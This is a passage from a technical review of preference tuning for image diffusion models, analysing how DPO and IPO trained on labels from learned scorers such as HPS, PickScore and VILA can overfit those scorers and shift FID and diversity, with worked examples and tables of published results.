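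The result also applies to the share of images with a given property, such as strong colours. If that share is h, it changes with λ at a rate of h(1 − h) times the difference in average score between images with and without the property. Suppose half the images have strong colours and score 0.2 higher on average, with no other difference in scores. At λ = 1, their share has risen from 50% to 55%. Scorer errors unrelated to colour leave the share unchanged.

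The relevant covariance is among images for the same prompt. Two scorers may agree closely across prompts because some prompts are easy and others hard, yet favour opposite images for each prompt. A correlation pooled over many prompts can therefore have the wrong sign.

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, give the total change in the mean of m from the base model to p_λ, rather than the rate. This change equals the covariance, over the base model's images, between m and the weight exp(λs)/E_ref[exp(λs)]. A developer could therefore score a batch of base-model images on both s and m and forecast, before any training, which way the mean of m should move. The forecast becomes unreliable at large λ, where a few high-scoring images carry almost all the weight. Sargood and colleagues name ImageReward, CLIP and PickScore as imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, but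 their method steers a model during generation and does not change its parameters.

A related formula in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) measures how far the scorer's errors move the model from the one that the true reward would have produced. The KL divergence between the two models is half of a weighted average of the error's variance, taken over a series of models between them. A constant error has no variance, so it doesn't change the model. The formula gives only the size of the shift, so the covariances are still needed to find which metrics get worse.

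The covariance can also change as the model changes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the case where it switches from positive to negative, so true quality rises and then falls. The result does not apply to FID, because FID compares sets of images rather than averaging individual scores.

### A worked example

Suppose that images for one prompt vary in two ways, faithfulness to the prompt (f) and gloss (g). Under the base model, both are standard normal variables, independent of each other. The labelling scorer counts gloss twice as heavily as faithfulness, and another metric counts gloss as a fault:

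s = 0.5f + g

m = f − 0.6g

Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(af) shifts its mean from 0 to a and leaves its spread unchanged. The factor exp(λs) therefore moves the mean of f to 0.5λ and the mean of g to λ. At λ = 1, which means beta is also 1, the averages are as follows:

| Quantity | Base model | Tuned model, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness f | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gloss g | 0 | 1 |
| Labelling score s | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.25 |
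| Other metric m | 0 | 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.1 |

The covariance result gives the same answer. The variance of s is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, and the covariance of m and s is 1 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.1. Both are constant across the family because the spread of f and g doesn't change.

The other metric, m, falls because training on the scorer's labels raises gloss twice as much as faithfulness, and m subtracts 0.6 for every unit of gloss. If m subtracted only 0.4, it would rise by 0.1. A small difference in how heavily a held-out scorer penalizes gloss would therefore determine whether an evaluation reports overfitting.

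The contrast looks larger in win rates. When one image from each model is compared, the tuned model wins 79% of the time on s and 48% on m. Halving beta, so that λ = 2, changes these figures to 94% and 45%, although the mean of m has fallen by only 0.2.

### Labels that never vary

The DPO loss leads to p* only if the labels vary as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. If two images' scores differ by 2, for example, 88 of every 100 labels should favour the higher-scoring image and 12 the other. The average loss over those labels is lowest when the margin is exactly 2, because a wider margin would increase the loss on the 12 contrary labels by more than it reduced the loss on the other 88.

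A learned scorer gives the same pair the same label all 100 times. With no contrary labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. Beta still affects how much the model must change to reach a given margin, but it no longer determines where the widening should stop.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one option always beats another, the DPO loss is lowest when the losing option has zero probability, whatever the value of beta. They trained a small model on three options, a, b and c, with a beating both others and b beating c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every beta they tried. A scorer always ranks options in a consistent order like this, because numerical scores can't produce a cycle in which a beats b, b beats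 c and c beats a.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target. It measures the same log-ratio gap as DPO, but without the factor beta, and minimises its squared distance from 1/(2β):

loss = (log[p_θ(x⁺|c)/p_ref(x⁺|c)] − log[p_θ(x⁻|c)/p_ref(x⁻|c)] − 1/(2β))²

IPO penalises a gap that is too wide as much as one that is too narrow. For two options that start out equally likely, with one always preferred, IPO gives the preferred option a probability of 51% when beta is 10, 62% when beta is 1 and 99% when beta is 0.1. DPO's optimum is 100% in all three cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also says that IPO's fixed target provides a restraint that DPO lacks.

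IPO sets the same target for a near tie as for an obvious difference, so it doesn't recover the information in the discarded scores. In Lee and colleagues' single-scorer runs, IPO resisted overfitting better than DPO but generally gained less.

An image model won't reach an infinite margin in practice, because it uses one set of weights for all prompts and so can't fit each pair separately, and because training ends after a limited number of steps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as another form of restraint. Lee and colleagues trained SDXL for at most 10,000 steps, generated test images every 1,000 steps, and kept the version with the highest win rate. Choosing the stopping point this way provides some of the restraint that beta would otherwise provide. If the labelling scorer also computes that win rate, its errors affect both the labels and the choice of final model.

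### Few pairs, and pairs from other models

The covariance result assumes that training covers every image the model could generate. Real training uses a limited set of pairs, and any one kind of image may appear in only a few of them.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that chance results for options that appear rarely in the data can mislead both DPO and IPO. One of their constructions has three options with true rewards between 0 and 1. The best option appears often in the data, while a poor one appears rarely but happens to win. If the true rewards differ by 1, the poor option wins a single comparison 27% of the time. At any beta, the trained model has at least about a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward. In another construction, the base model is already as good as possible, but a good option appears rarely and happens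 to lose, so training makes the model worse.

These failures can occur even when the tuned model stays close to the base model. Rashidinejad and Tian also limit how extreme their model can become, so their result doesn't depend on infinite margins, unlike that of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

Their proofs assume that labels are wrong by chance, as they can be when people choose. A learned scorer would give the same pair the same label again, so collecting more labels for that pair wouldn't correct a mistake. Chance instead affects which images the scorer compares. If only two images in the data show a person underwater and the scorer misjudges both, the model has no other evidence about such images.

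Using images from other models adds a further problem. Lee and colleagues used only images from the model they were tuning, but Karthik and colleagues combined images from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Cascade and PixArt-Σ. If one generator's images usually win, preferred images differ from rejected ones partly in that generator's style. The model being tuned may be unable to reproduce that style, or may copy its superficial features without the qualities that earned high scores.

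A pair also constrains only the ratio between its two images' probabilities, which leaves the rest of the model free. Suppose that a base model generates three images with equal probability, and only the first two appear in a pair. Training might move the probabilities to 91%, 9% and 0%, or to 2%, 0.2% and 97.8%. The first image is about ten times as likely as the second in both cases, so the DPO loss is practically the same. But in the second case, the model nearly always generates the third image, which the scorer never rated. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove a similar point for IPO: when the data omit an option that the base model can produce, infinitely many models minimise the loss.

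### Making the rejected image worse

The diffusion loss depends only on the difference d(x⁺) − d(x⁻). Training can widen the gap by denoising the preferred image better or the rejected image worse. With beta at 2,000, changes in denoising error of −0.001 on the preferred image and +0.001 on the rejected one give a margin of 4. Changes of +0.001 and +0.003 give the same margin, although the tuned model denoises both images worse than the base model did.

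Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and tracked the errors on the preferred and rejected images over 2,000 steps. The gap between them widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, and image quality could deteriorate as training went on.

Their explanation comes from the gradients. Let g⁺ be the direction in which a change to the weights raises the preferred image's error fastest, and g⁻ the same for the rejected image. The length of each gradient shows how fast its error rises. A training step moves the weights by a small amount η along −g⁺ + g⁻, which changes the error on the preferred image by approximately

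−η(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

If the two gradients point in similar directions and g⁻ is long enough, g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖² and the preferred image's error rises. For example, suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2, and their dot product is 1.5. One step raises the preferred image's error by 0.5η and the rejected image's by 2.5η. The gap still grows by 2η, so the loss falls. Similar gradients are plausible because the two images share a prompt and often much of their content.

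Fu and colleagues' remedy shrinks the rejected image's gradient whenever it would raise the preferred image's error. They report that it outperformed existing methods on automated measures of preference, aesthetics and prompt alignment, which supports their diagnosis. For speed, they compute the correction from the network's outputs instead of its weights, so the protection is approximate. The problem comes from the loss, so it could arise even when humans, rather than a learned scorer, label the pairs.

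These departures explain how a run can fail to raise even the score from the scorer that labelled its training pairs. The guarantee of a rising score applies to the family p_λ, and a DPO run can leave that family. The loss measures how well the model denoises stored images, while the final evaluation scores new images that the model generates from pure noise over many steps. If the model has become worse at denoising even the preferred images, its mistakes can accumulate over those steps and produce images that the labelling scorer rates below the base model's. The training loss can fall throughout such a run, so a developer can discover the failure only by generating and scoring new images.

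## Experiments that vary the scorer used for labelling

A few teams have tuned the same image model several times with DPO, changing only the scorer that labelled the pairs, and then evaluated every tuned model on several scores. The results form a grid, with a row for each labelling scorer and a column for each evaluation score. Metric overfitting would appear as a row with a large gain in the labelling scorer's own column and no change or losses in the others. Each column shows which scorer's labels raise that score most.

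### Four scorers on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Tamboli and colleagues relabelled the Pick-a-Pic pairs with each of four scorers. The HPS run that lost heavily on LAION Aesthetic is one of these four runs. The table gives win rates against the untuned model, and the last row shows ordinary Diffusion-DPO, which uses the human choices.

| Labels from | HPS | CLIP similarity | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
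| HPS | 89.90% | 49.49% | 56.90% | 14.48% |
| CLIP | 11.45% | 57.91% | 58.92% | 63.30% |
| PickScore | 80.47% | 58.25% | 43.77% | 47.81% |
| Aesthetic | 52.19% | 26.94% | 56.23% | 57.58% |
| People | 70.71% | 57.24% | 56.23% | 52.86% |

Three of the four scorers, HPS, CLIP and Aesthetic, fit the pattern of metric overfitting. Training on labels from each one raised its own score and sharply lowered one other score. The drop in CLIP similarity under Aesthetic labels is the easiest to explain, since the Aesthetic scorer doesn't take the prompt as input. PickScore is the exception, because the model trained on its labels lost to the untuned model on PickScore but easily beat it on HPS.

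HPS is the only score that rises most when training uses its own labels. CLIP similarity rises slightly more with PickScore's labels than with its own, the Aesthetic score rises more with CLIP's, and PickScore is higher with any other scorer's labels than with its own.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Tamboli and colleagues don't give the number of prompts behind this table, but it was almost certainly 297, because every win rate is a whole number of 297ths (89.90% is 267/297 and 14.48% is 43/297). With 297 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.7 points. The three sharp losses are far outside that range, but PickScore's 43.77% is only just outside it. The true change for PickScore could therefore be close to zero, though a substantial gain is very unlikely.

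On CLIP similarity, PickScore's labels beat CLIP's by a single prompt. On the Aesthetic score, CLIP's labels beat Aesthetic's by 17 prompts. Chance could produce either difference. PickScore is the only scorer for which there is good evidence that another scorer's labels work better than its own. The standard error covers only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

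Scoring only each model's best of five images also exaggerates the difference between the models. The best of five varies less than a single image does, so the same improvement in quality produces a higher win rate. If scores are normally distributed and tuning raises them by half a standard deviation, the tuned model wins 64% of comparisons between single images but 70% between the best of five. The human-labelled run had a high win rate even though it raised the average HPS only from 0.2708 to 0.2730, about a sixth of the standard deviation across the base model's images (0.0130). Taking the best of five also favours a model whose images vary more, even if their average is no better.

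On Stable Diffusion 1.5, human labels, which serve as a control, raised three of the four scores and left Aesthetic roughly unchanged, so the collapse on Aesthetic seems to come from the HPS labels. On SDXL, however, Tamboli and colleagues report that the human-labelled model won on 78% of Pick-a-Pic prompts by HPS but only 21% by Aesthetic, and on 14% of HPDv2 prompts by Aesthetic. The SDXL figures are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 prompts, but sampling error could not plausibly explain results as far from 50% as 14% and 21%. A large gain on HPS and a collapse on Aesthetic can therefore occur together even when no scorer labelled the training pairs.

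Something other than the labels may also explain why PickScore's labels failed. Tamboli and colleagues' full method replaces the reference model with the current model every 100 steps, which lets the tuned model drift further from where it began. It is unclear whether the single-scorer runs did this too. Another run combined the moving reference with a single set of labels, probably the human ones. Its win rates were 82.49% on HPS, 62.29% on CLIP similarity, 46.13% on PickScore and 43.43% on Aesthetic, close to those for PickScore's labels. If that run did use human labels, the moving reference alone was enough to turn a gain on PickScore into a loss.

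### Three scorers on SDXL

Lee and colleagues labelled their pairs, the best and worst of 16 SDXL images, with MPS (overall preference), VQAScore (match to the prompt) or VILA (aesthetic appeal). They tested the tuned models on PartiPrompts, a public set of more than 1,600 prompts, and found these win rates over the base model with DPO:

| Labels from | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 58.5% | 49.3% | 61.7% |
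| VQAScore | 53.1% | 50.6% | 55.9% |
| VILA | 52.6% | 46.4% | 81.8% |

VILA's labels give the clearest case of overfitting. The model trained on them had a win rate of 81.8% on VILA but only 46.4% on VQAScore, while MPS rose slightly. With one image per prompt, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the loss on VQAScore is probably real, though much smaller than any of the three sharp losses on Stable Diffusion 1.5. VILA and LAION Aesthetic both score images without using the prompt, and in both experiments training on their labels made images match the prompts less well.

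The other two rows look different. MPS's labels raised VILA more than they raised MPS itself. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the scorers, since aesthetic appeal is a large part of overall quality. Correlation explains why VILA rose, but not why it rose more than MPS. In the ideal case of the covariance result, with normally distributed scores, a model always has its highest win rate on the scorer that labelled its training pairs, because no other score can correlate better with the labels. The MPS run must have departed from that ideal in some way.

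Training on VQAScore's labels barely changed VQAScore. The 50.6% is within sampling error of no change, and both other scores rose more. From this row alone, a developer might conclude that the labels carried little information about prompt matching or that SDXL couldn't learn it from them, but the grid can't distinguish between these explanations.

Each score improves most when its own scorer labels the pairs, unlike in the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On VQAScore, however, training with its own labels beats training with MPS's by only 1.3 points. With VILA's labels, replacing DPO with IPO narrows the trade-off, giving 76.1% on VILA and 48.5% on VQAScore.

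Lee and colleagues also compared PickScore's labels with human ones, using the prompts of Pick-a-Pic v2 in both cases. The table shows average scores on PartiPrompts, with the untuned model's scores from another of their experiments on the same prompts:

| SDXL model | PickScore | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | not given | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| Human labels | 22.71 | 11.59 | 0.834 | 6.049 |
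| PickScore labels | 22.74 | 11.59 | 0.825 | 6.074 |

Training on PickScore's labels raised MPS as much as training on human labels did, and raised VILA slightly more. But PickScore's labels left VQAScore unchanged, while human labels improved it. This would fit the earlier finding that PickScore sometimes scores the more attractive image above the more faithful one. The gap in VQAScore may not come from the labels alone, though, because the human labels were for older images from several models and PickScore's were for new images from SDXL.

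The human-labelled row also casts doubt on the Aesthetic results. Tamboli and colleagues found that SDXL trained on human labels won on only 26% of PartiPrompts when scored by LAION Aesthetic. Lee and colleagues found that training on human labels raised the average VILA score on the same prompts. The two scorers of aesthetic appeal give opposite results for nominally the same training method, so a sharp drop on LAION Aesthetic alone is weak evidence that the images have become less attractive.

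### HPSv2.1, human and random labels

Karthik and colleagues report the most favourable result for a single scorer. They used HPSv2.1, a later version of HPS, to label pairs of images from four generators, and trained SDXL on them with DPO. They repeated the training with random labels and compared both models with one trained with DPO on the human labels of Pick-a-Pic v2. They tested the models on long, detailed prompts from DPG-Bench.

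| SDXL model | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| Random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| Human labels, older images | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |

DSG is the question-based measure of prompt-following, and Q-Align uses a multimodal language model to rate visual quality. HPSv2.1's labels improved all three measures more than human labels did. None of the three was the labelling scorer, so the gains can't simply come from using HPSv2.1 for both labelling and evaluation.

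Karthik and colleagues don't report the tuned model's HPSv2.1 score, so readers can't tell whether it rose out of proportion to the other scores. They also don't report FID or CLIPScore. The result contradicts the idea that training on one scorer's labels must worsen results on other measures, but it can't show that the model avoided overfitting altogether.

Training on random labels raised DSG by 1.01 points, about 30% of the gain from HPSv2.1's labels, while the other two measures barely moved. The DSG gain is unexpected because random labels should do almost nothing. They favour each image in a pair half the time, and the average of the two possible DPO losses is lowest when the margin is zero, which is where the base model starts.

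One possible reason is that some of the training images came from stronger generators than SDXL, and training on them changed the model in ways the expected loss doesn't capture. Noise is another possible reason, and it can't be ruled out because the table has no error estimates. Whatever the cause, the random-label run is a fairer baseline than untuned SDXL. The model trained on HPSv2.1's labels scored higher than that run by 2.38 points on DSG, 1.80 on VQAScore and 0.09 on Q-Align.

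The choice of images also matters. In a related run with several scorers' labels and a ranking version of the loss, Karthik and colleagues replaced the images from four generators with images from SDXL alone. DSG fell only from 79.26 to 78.40, but Q-Align fell from 0.81 to 0.74, close to the untuned model's score. Much of the improvement in visual quality under HPSv2.1's labels may therefore depend on giving the scorer better images to choose from. So may HPSv2.1's lead over human labels, which Karthik and colleagues credit partly to the newer images.

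### Nine scorers on image inpainting

The largest grid of experiments comes from inpainting, in which a model fills a masked part of an existing picture according to a prompt. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tuned two models: BrushNet, a diffusion model with an older type of network, and FLUX.1 Fill, a newer model built on a transformer. Only the scorer changed between runs. It picked the best and worst of 16 candidates that the model generated for each masked picture and prompt. DPO then trained on these pairs for 2,000 steps, with beta at 2,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷.

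Three of the nine scorers are new to this report. UnifiedReward judges both image generation and image understanding, Perception Encoder is a newer relative of CLIP, and HPSv3 is a successor to HPSv2 with a larger network and more human comparisons. All nine scored every tuned model on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench. GPT-4 also rated the results out of 100 for aesthetic quality, coherent structure and match to the prompt. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work but reprinted the same grid, so the two papers count as one experiment.

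Each labelling scorer was tested with two models on two benchmarks, which gives four results on its own score and 32 on the other eight scores. The table shows how many results in each group were higher than the untuned model's. The last two columns give the change in GPT-4's rating, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Labels from | Own score rose (of 4) | Own score highest of the nine runs (of 4) | Other scores rose (of 32) | GPT-4, BrushNet | GPT-4, FLUX.1 Fill |
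|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 2 | 1 | 31 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| LAION Aesthetic | 4 | 2 | 29 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| ImageReward | 4 | 0 | 27 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| PickScore | 4 | 2 | 23 | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| HPSv2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| VQAScore | 2 | 0 | 24 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 4 | 0 | 30 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Perception Encoder | 3 | 0 | 28 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| HPSv3 | 4 | 1 | 30 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

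The labelling scorer's score rose in 31 of 36 cases (86%), and the other scores rose in 254 of 288 (88%). If these runs had mostly overfitted to their labelling scorers, the first percentage should be well above the second. Training on a scorer's labels produced the highest value of that score among the nine runs in only 10 of 36 cases, eight of them on BrushNet. For FLUX.1 Fill, training on CLIPScore's labels produced the lowest CLIPScore of the nine runs on both benchmarks, slightly below the untuned model's.

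Such failures are weak evidence that CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder are unreliable evaluators, though Shen and colleagues take them as a sign of this. A scorer can evaluate finished images accurately and still give labels that a model learns little from, and the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the labelling score will rise.

The random-label control supports the view that most of the gains are real. With random labels, 20 of the 36 scores rose, 14 fell and two stayed the same, roughly what chance would give. GPT-4's rating fell slightly in all four cases, by 0.04 to 0.42 points. Yuan and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.4 and 1.2 points for GPT-4's ratings of the two untuned models, so these falls are within the noise. These random labels were applied to images the tuned model generated itself, unlike those on SDXL, so a stronger generator could not have raised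 the scores.

The control also shows how small some of the scorers' gains are. On EditBench, random labels raised BrushNet's CLIPScore from 27.337 to 27.631, and only two of the nine scorers, CLIPScore and HPSv2, provided labels that raised it more. Many of the increases are in the second or third decimal place, which a count of improved scores doesn't show.

PickScore's labels on BrushNet come nearest to the expected pattern. On both benchmarks PickScore reached its highest value of the nine runs, while CLIPScore and HPSv2 fell below the untuned model's:

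| BrushNet | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushBench, untuned | 22.133 | 26.415 | 27.509 | 79.391 |
| BrushBench, PickScore labels | 22.254 | 26.397 | 27.322 | 82.726 |
| EditBench, untuned | 20.616 | 27.337 | 23.076 | 57.046 |
| EditBench, PickScore labels | 20.732 | 27.199 | 22.933 | 59.550 |

GPT-4 gave this run its best rating of the nine on both benchmarks, although the run looks like overfitting by the two held-out scorers alone. On 500 pairs of inpainting results, GPT-4 chose the same image as human volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. GPT-4's lead over HPSv2 is not large for a sample of that size, so its rating isn't conclusive. Still, a gain on the labelling scorer with losses on two others can evidently occur even when images improve.

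Training on HPSv2's labels raised all 32 of the other scores, but GPT-4's rating on BrushNet rose by only 0.5 and 0.6 points. Shen and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with many of the public scorers, so they all reward the same superficial changes. If so, a developer could check the model on eight held-out scorers and find no problem.

Shen and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of candidates per prompt and the amount of training data. With HPSv2's labels, both changes improved the scores from Aesthetic, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, but GPT-4's rating fell in the later stages. These runs no longer held the training method fixed, because the researchers had tuned the settings separately for each scorer. On BrushNet, they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for HPSv2 and 10⁻⁷ for PickScore. That hundredfold difference could by itself account for the decline, so the comparison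 can't show that HPSv2's labels are more harmful than PickScore's.

Yuan and colleagues looked for the shared bias by asking GPT-4 to rate the tuned models' images for brightness, complexity of composition and colour. On BrushNet, the model trained on HPSv2's labels scored 79.2, 83.0 and 81.3, and the model trained on PickScore's labels scored 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6. On FLUX.1 Fill, the model trained on HPSv2's labels also scored higher on all three properties, but by less than 1.2 points each. A second judge, Qwen3-VL, ranked the two label sources in the same order on every property for both BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

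The two scorers' training data may explain part of this. In 1,000 pairs from HPDv2, on which HPSv2 was trained, the preferred images scored 1.4 points higher than the rejected ones for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In 1,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. These figures could account for HPSv2's bias towards bright, busy pictures, but not for the opposite bias that Yuan and colleagues see in PickScore, because Pick-a-Pic's users showed almost no preference either way. The comparison leaves out the untuned models, so PickScore's labels may have left brightness and colour unchanged while HPSv2's raised them.

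The same bias can help one model and harm another. BrushNet already produces vivid images, and HPSv2's labels made some of them unnaturally bright. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images, and HPSv2's labels gave it the highest GPT-4 rating of the nine on both benchmarks. This difference is expected from the covariance result, because the covariance between two scores depends on which images the base model produces.

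The directions of the biases in these results probably carry over to ordinary text-to-image generation better than the sizes of the effects. The pipeline is almost the same, with pairs from the model's own images, public scorers and the DPO loss. But an inpainting model can change only the masked area, and the surrounding picture limits the composition, colours and lighting that would look right there. The model therefore has less room to exploit a scorer, and the fixed surroundings dilute any change in the score of the whole picture. The training was also light, with PickScore's labels raising BrushNet's PickScore by only 0.12 points on both benchmarks. For these reasons, the scarcity of damage in this grid is weak evidence that whole-image models would be equally safe.

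### No direct test with both FID and CLIPScore

The most direct test of the claim about FID and CLIPScore would label fixed pairs with ImageReward alone or PickScore alone, train a text-to-image model with DPO, and report both measures before and after. The published literature appears to contain no such experiment. All the grids above lack FID, and the studies that come closest each miss something else as well:

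- Tamboli and colleagues tested PickScore's labels on a text-to-image model and measured CLIP similarity, which rose. They did not test ImageReward's labels.
- Lee and colleagues tested PickScore's labels on SDXL but reported neither FID nor CLIPScore.
- Shen and colleagues tested ImageReward and PickScore separately and reported CLIPScore, but only for inpainting.
- Jiang and colleagues tested both scorers separately on SD-Turbo and reported CLIP similarity, but renewed the pairs throughout training.

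The last two experiments give different results for ImageReward. In the SD-Turbo run, labelling with ImageReward lowered CLIP similarity. In the inpainting runs, it raised CLIPScore in all four cases, though never by more than 0.21 points and in one case by less than random labels did. The SD-Turbo run optimised ImageReward much further and kept ranking new images from the changing model, so either difference might explain the drop in CLIP similarity. These experiments don't show what would happen to FID.

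### The same labels in different experiments

If each scorer had characteristic blind spots, training on its labels should lower the same scores in every experiment. Three of the experiments used labels from HPS, CLIP and PickScore and evaluated with those three scorers and LAION Aesthetic, so they can be compared directly. For SD-Turbo, the table gives the average score before and after tuning, from Jiang and colleagues' grid. For inpainting, it gives the number of cases, out of four, in which the score rose.

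| Labels from | Score | Stable Diffusion 1.5, win rate | SD-Turbo, renewed pairs | Inpainting, cases that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS | 89.90% | 35.80 to 39.42 | 4 |
| HPS | CLIP | 49.49% | 26.47 to 27.82 | 4 |
| HPS | PickScore | 56.90% | 21.88 to 21.13 | 4 |
| HPS | Aesthetic | 14.48% | 6.05 to 5.40 | 4 |
| CLIP | HPS | 11.45% | 35.80 to 36.82 | 4 |
| CLIP | CLIP | 57.91% | 26.47 to 28.62 | 2 |
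| CLIP | PickScore | 58.92% | 21.88 to 21.04 | 4 |
| CLIP | Aesthetic | 63.30% | 6.05 to 5.49 | 4 |
| PickScore | HPS | 80.47% | 35.80 to 35.24 | 2 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 58.25% | 26.47 to 26.28 | 1 |
| PickScore | PickScore | 43.77% | 21.88 to 23.40 | 4 |
| PickScore | Aesthetic | 47.81% | 6.05 to 6.39 | 4 |

Only the first row shows a clear rise in every experiment. HPS's labels raised HPS each time, and by more than any other single scorer's labels did. Almost all the other results vary by experiment. With CLIP's labels, the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 model lost nearly nine in ten comparisons on HPS, but HPS rose on SD-Turbo and in every inpainting case. PickScore's labels raised PickScore in two of the three experiments, and the third may have used a moving reference.

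Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. The experiments may have used different versions of HPS, and a win rate between the best of five images is not the same as a change in the average score. But neither difference easily explains why CLIP's labels lowered HPS sharply in one experiment and raised it in the others. The experiments also differed in their base models, the images in their pairs and how strongly training kept the model close to the reference model, and each of these affects whether a score rises or falls.

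The strength of training also seems to matter. In the lightly trained inpainting models, PickScore's labels raised PickScore by 0.12 points, and most scores rose together. On SD-Turbo, PickScore's labels raised PickScore by 1.52 points, and training on any scorer's labels raised that scorer's score but lowered at least one other. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because HPSv2.1's labels improved visual quality and prompt matching by large margins on SDXL.

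Text-to-image models most consistently get worse at matching the prompt when the scorer that labels their training pairs ignores the prompt. Labels from LAION Aesthetic lowered CLIP similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and labels from VILA lowered VQAScore on SDXL. ImageReward and PickScore take the prompt as input, and their labels improved prompt matching in some experiments and worsened it in others. Developers have to test their labels on a particular model to know how they will affect it.

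## Why FID can rise and variety can fall

None of the grids comparing labelling scorers includes FID, so they don't show how preference tuning changes a model's images as a set. Tuning can raise FID by shifting the average of the image features or by narrowing their spread, since the formula has a term for each.

### The average and the spread

Take a single feature, such as brightness, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set. Suppose a tuned model's images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.6. With one feature, the FID formula gives

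(0.5 − 0)² + (0.6 − 1)² = 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41

The 0.25 comes from the brighter average image and the 0.16 from the narrower range of brightness. A full FID combines such differences across 2,048 features.

The ideal tuned model p* can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose the base model matches the reference set, with normally distributed brightness x, and the scorer likes a brightness of 0.78 best:

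s(x) = −(x − 0.78)²/2

Multiplying the base model's density by exp(s/β) gives another normal distribution, with mean 0.78/(1 + β) and variance 1/(1 + 1/β). At a beta of 0.56, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.6. As beta shrinks towards zero, the mean approaches 0.78 and the standard deviation approaches zero. The distance then approaches 0.61 + 1 = 1.61, and most of that comes from lost spread. In the earlier example with faithfulness and gloss, the spread stayed the same because the score kept rising with gloss. A scorer whose score peaks at one value narrows the spread as well as moving the average.

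*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form of this limit. If one image has the highest score for a prompt, the best possible model puts all its probability on that image as beta approaches zero. The KL penalty also protects only weakly against this at small but realistic values of beta. If the base model draws ten equally likely kinds of picture and the tuned model keeps only one of them, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. Dropping the other nine kinds therefore improves the training objective whenever it raises the average score by more than 2.3 times beta.

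FID is a poor measure of variety for two reasons. First, it squares the difference in spread, so if a feature's standard deviation is 1 in the reference images, a standard deviation of 1.4 in the generated images adds the same 0.16 as one of 0.6. Second, it pools images from many prompts, often with only one image per prompt. For example, differences between prompts might account for 80% of a feature's variance, and differences among images for the same prompt for the other 20%. If the tuned model then drew the same picture every time it got the same prompt, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 1 to 0.89, which would add about 0.01 to FID.

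### Distance from photographs and distance from the base model

Depending on the paper, FID compares generated images with either real photographs or images from the base model.

A tuned model's distance from photographs can fall while its distance from the base model rises. Suppose that photographs have a mean brightness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the base model's images have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The base model's distance from the photographs is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. If tuning changes only the mean, the distance from the photographs falls to 0.04 when the mean rises to 0, and grows to 1.04 when the mean drops to −1. The tuned model's distance from the base model is 0.25 in both cases.

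Even a large FID between a tuned model and its base model puts only loose limits on the tuned model's FID from photographs. The square root of FID behaves like distance on a map, where the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. If the base model has an FID of 13 from photographs and the tuned model has an FID of 18 from the base model, the tuned model's FID from photographs could be anywhere from about 0.4 to about 62. FID from the base model measures how far tuning moved the model, which can't by itself show harm. FID from photographs can be evidence of harm if the photographs show the kind of thing the prompts ask for and looking like a photograph is part of the goal.

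Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) used a third kind of reference set in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*. They measured FID against MJHQ-30K, a curated collection of images from the commercial generator Midjourney. Their method, LaSRO, is a form of direct reward training in which a second network learns to imitate ImageReward's rankings and its gradient updates the image model. It raised the average ImageReward score of a two-step generator from 0.781 to 0.998. Jia and colleagues knew that over-optimisation was a danger, so they used FID to choose which checkpoint to report from each run. The run may therefore have reached a higher score than 0.998 at another checkpoint.

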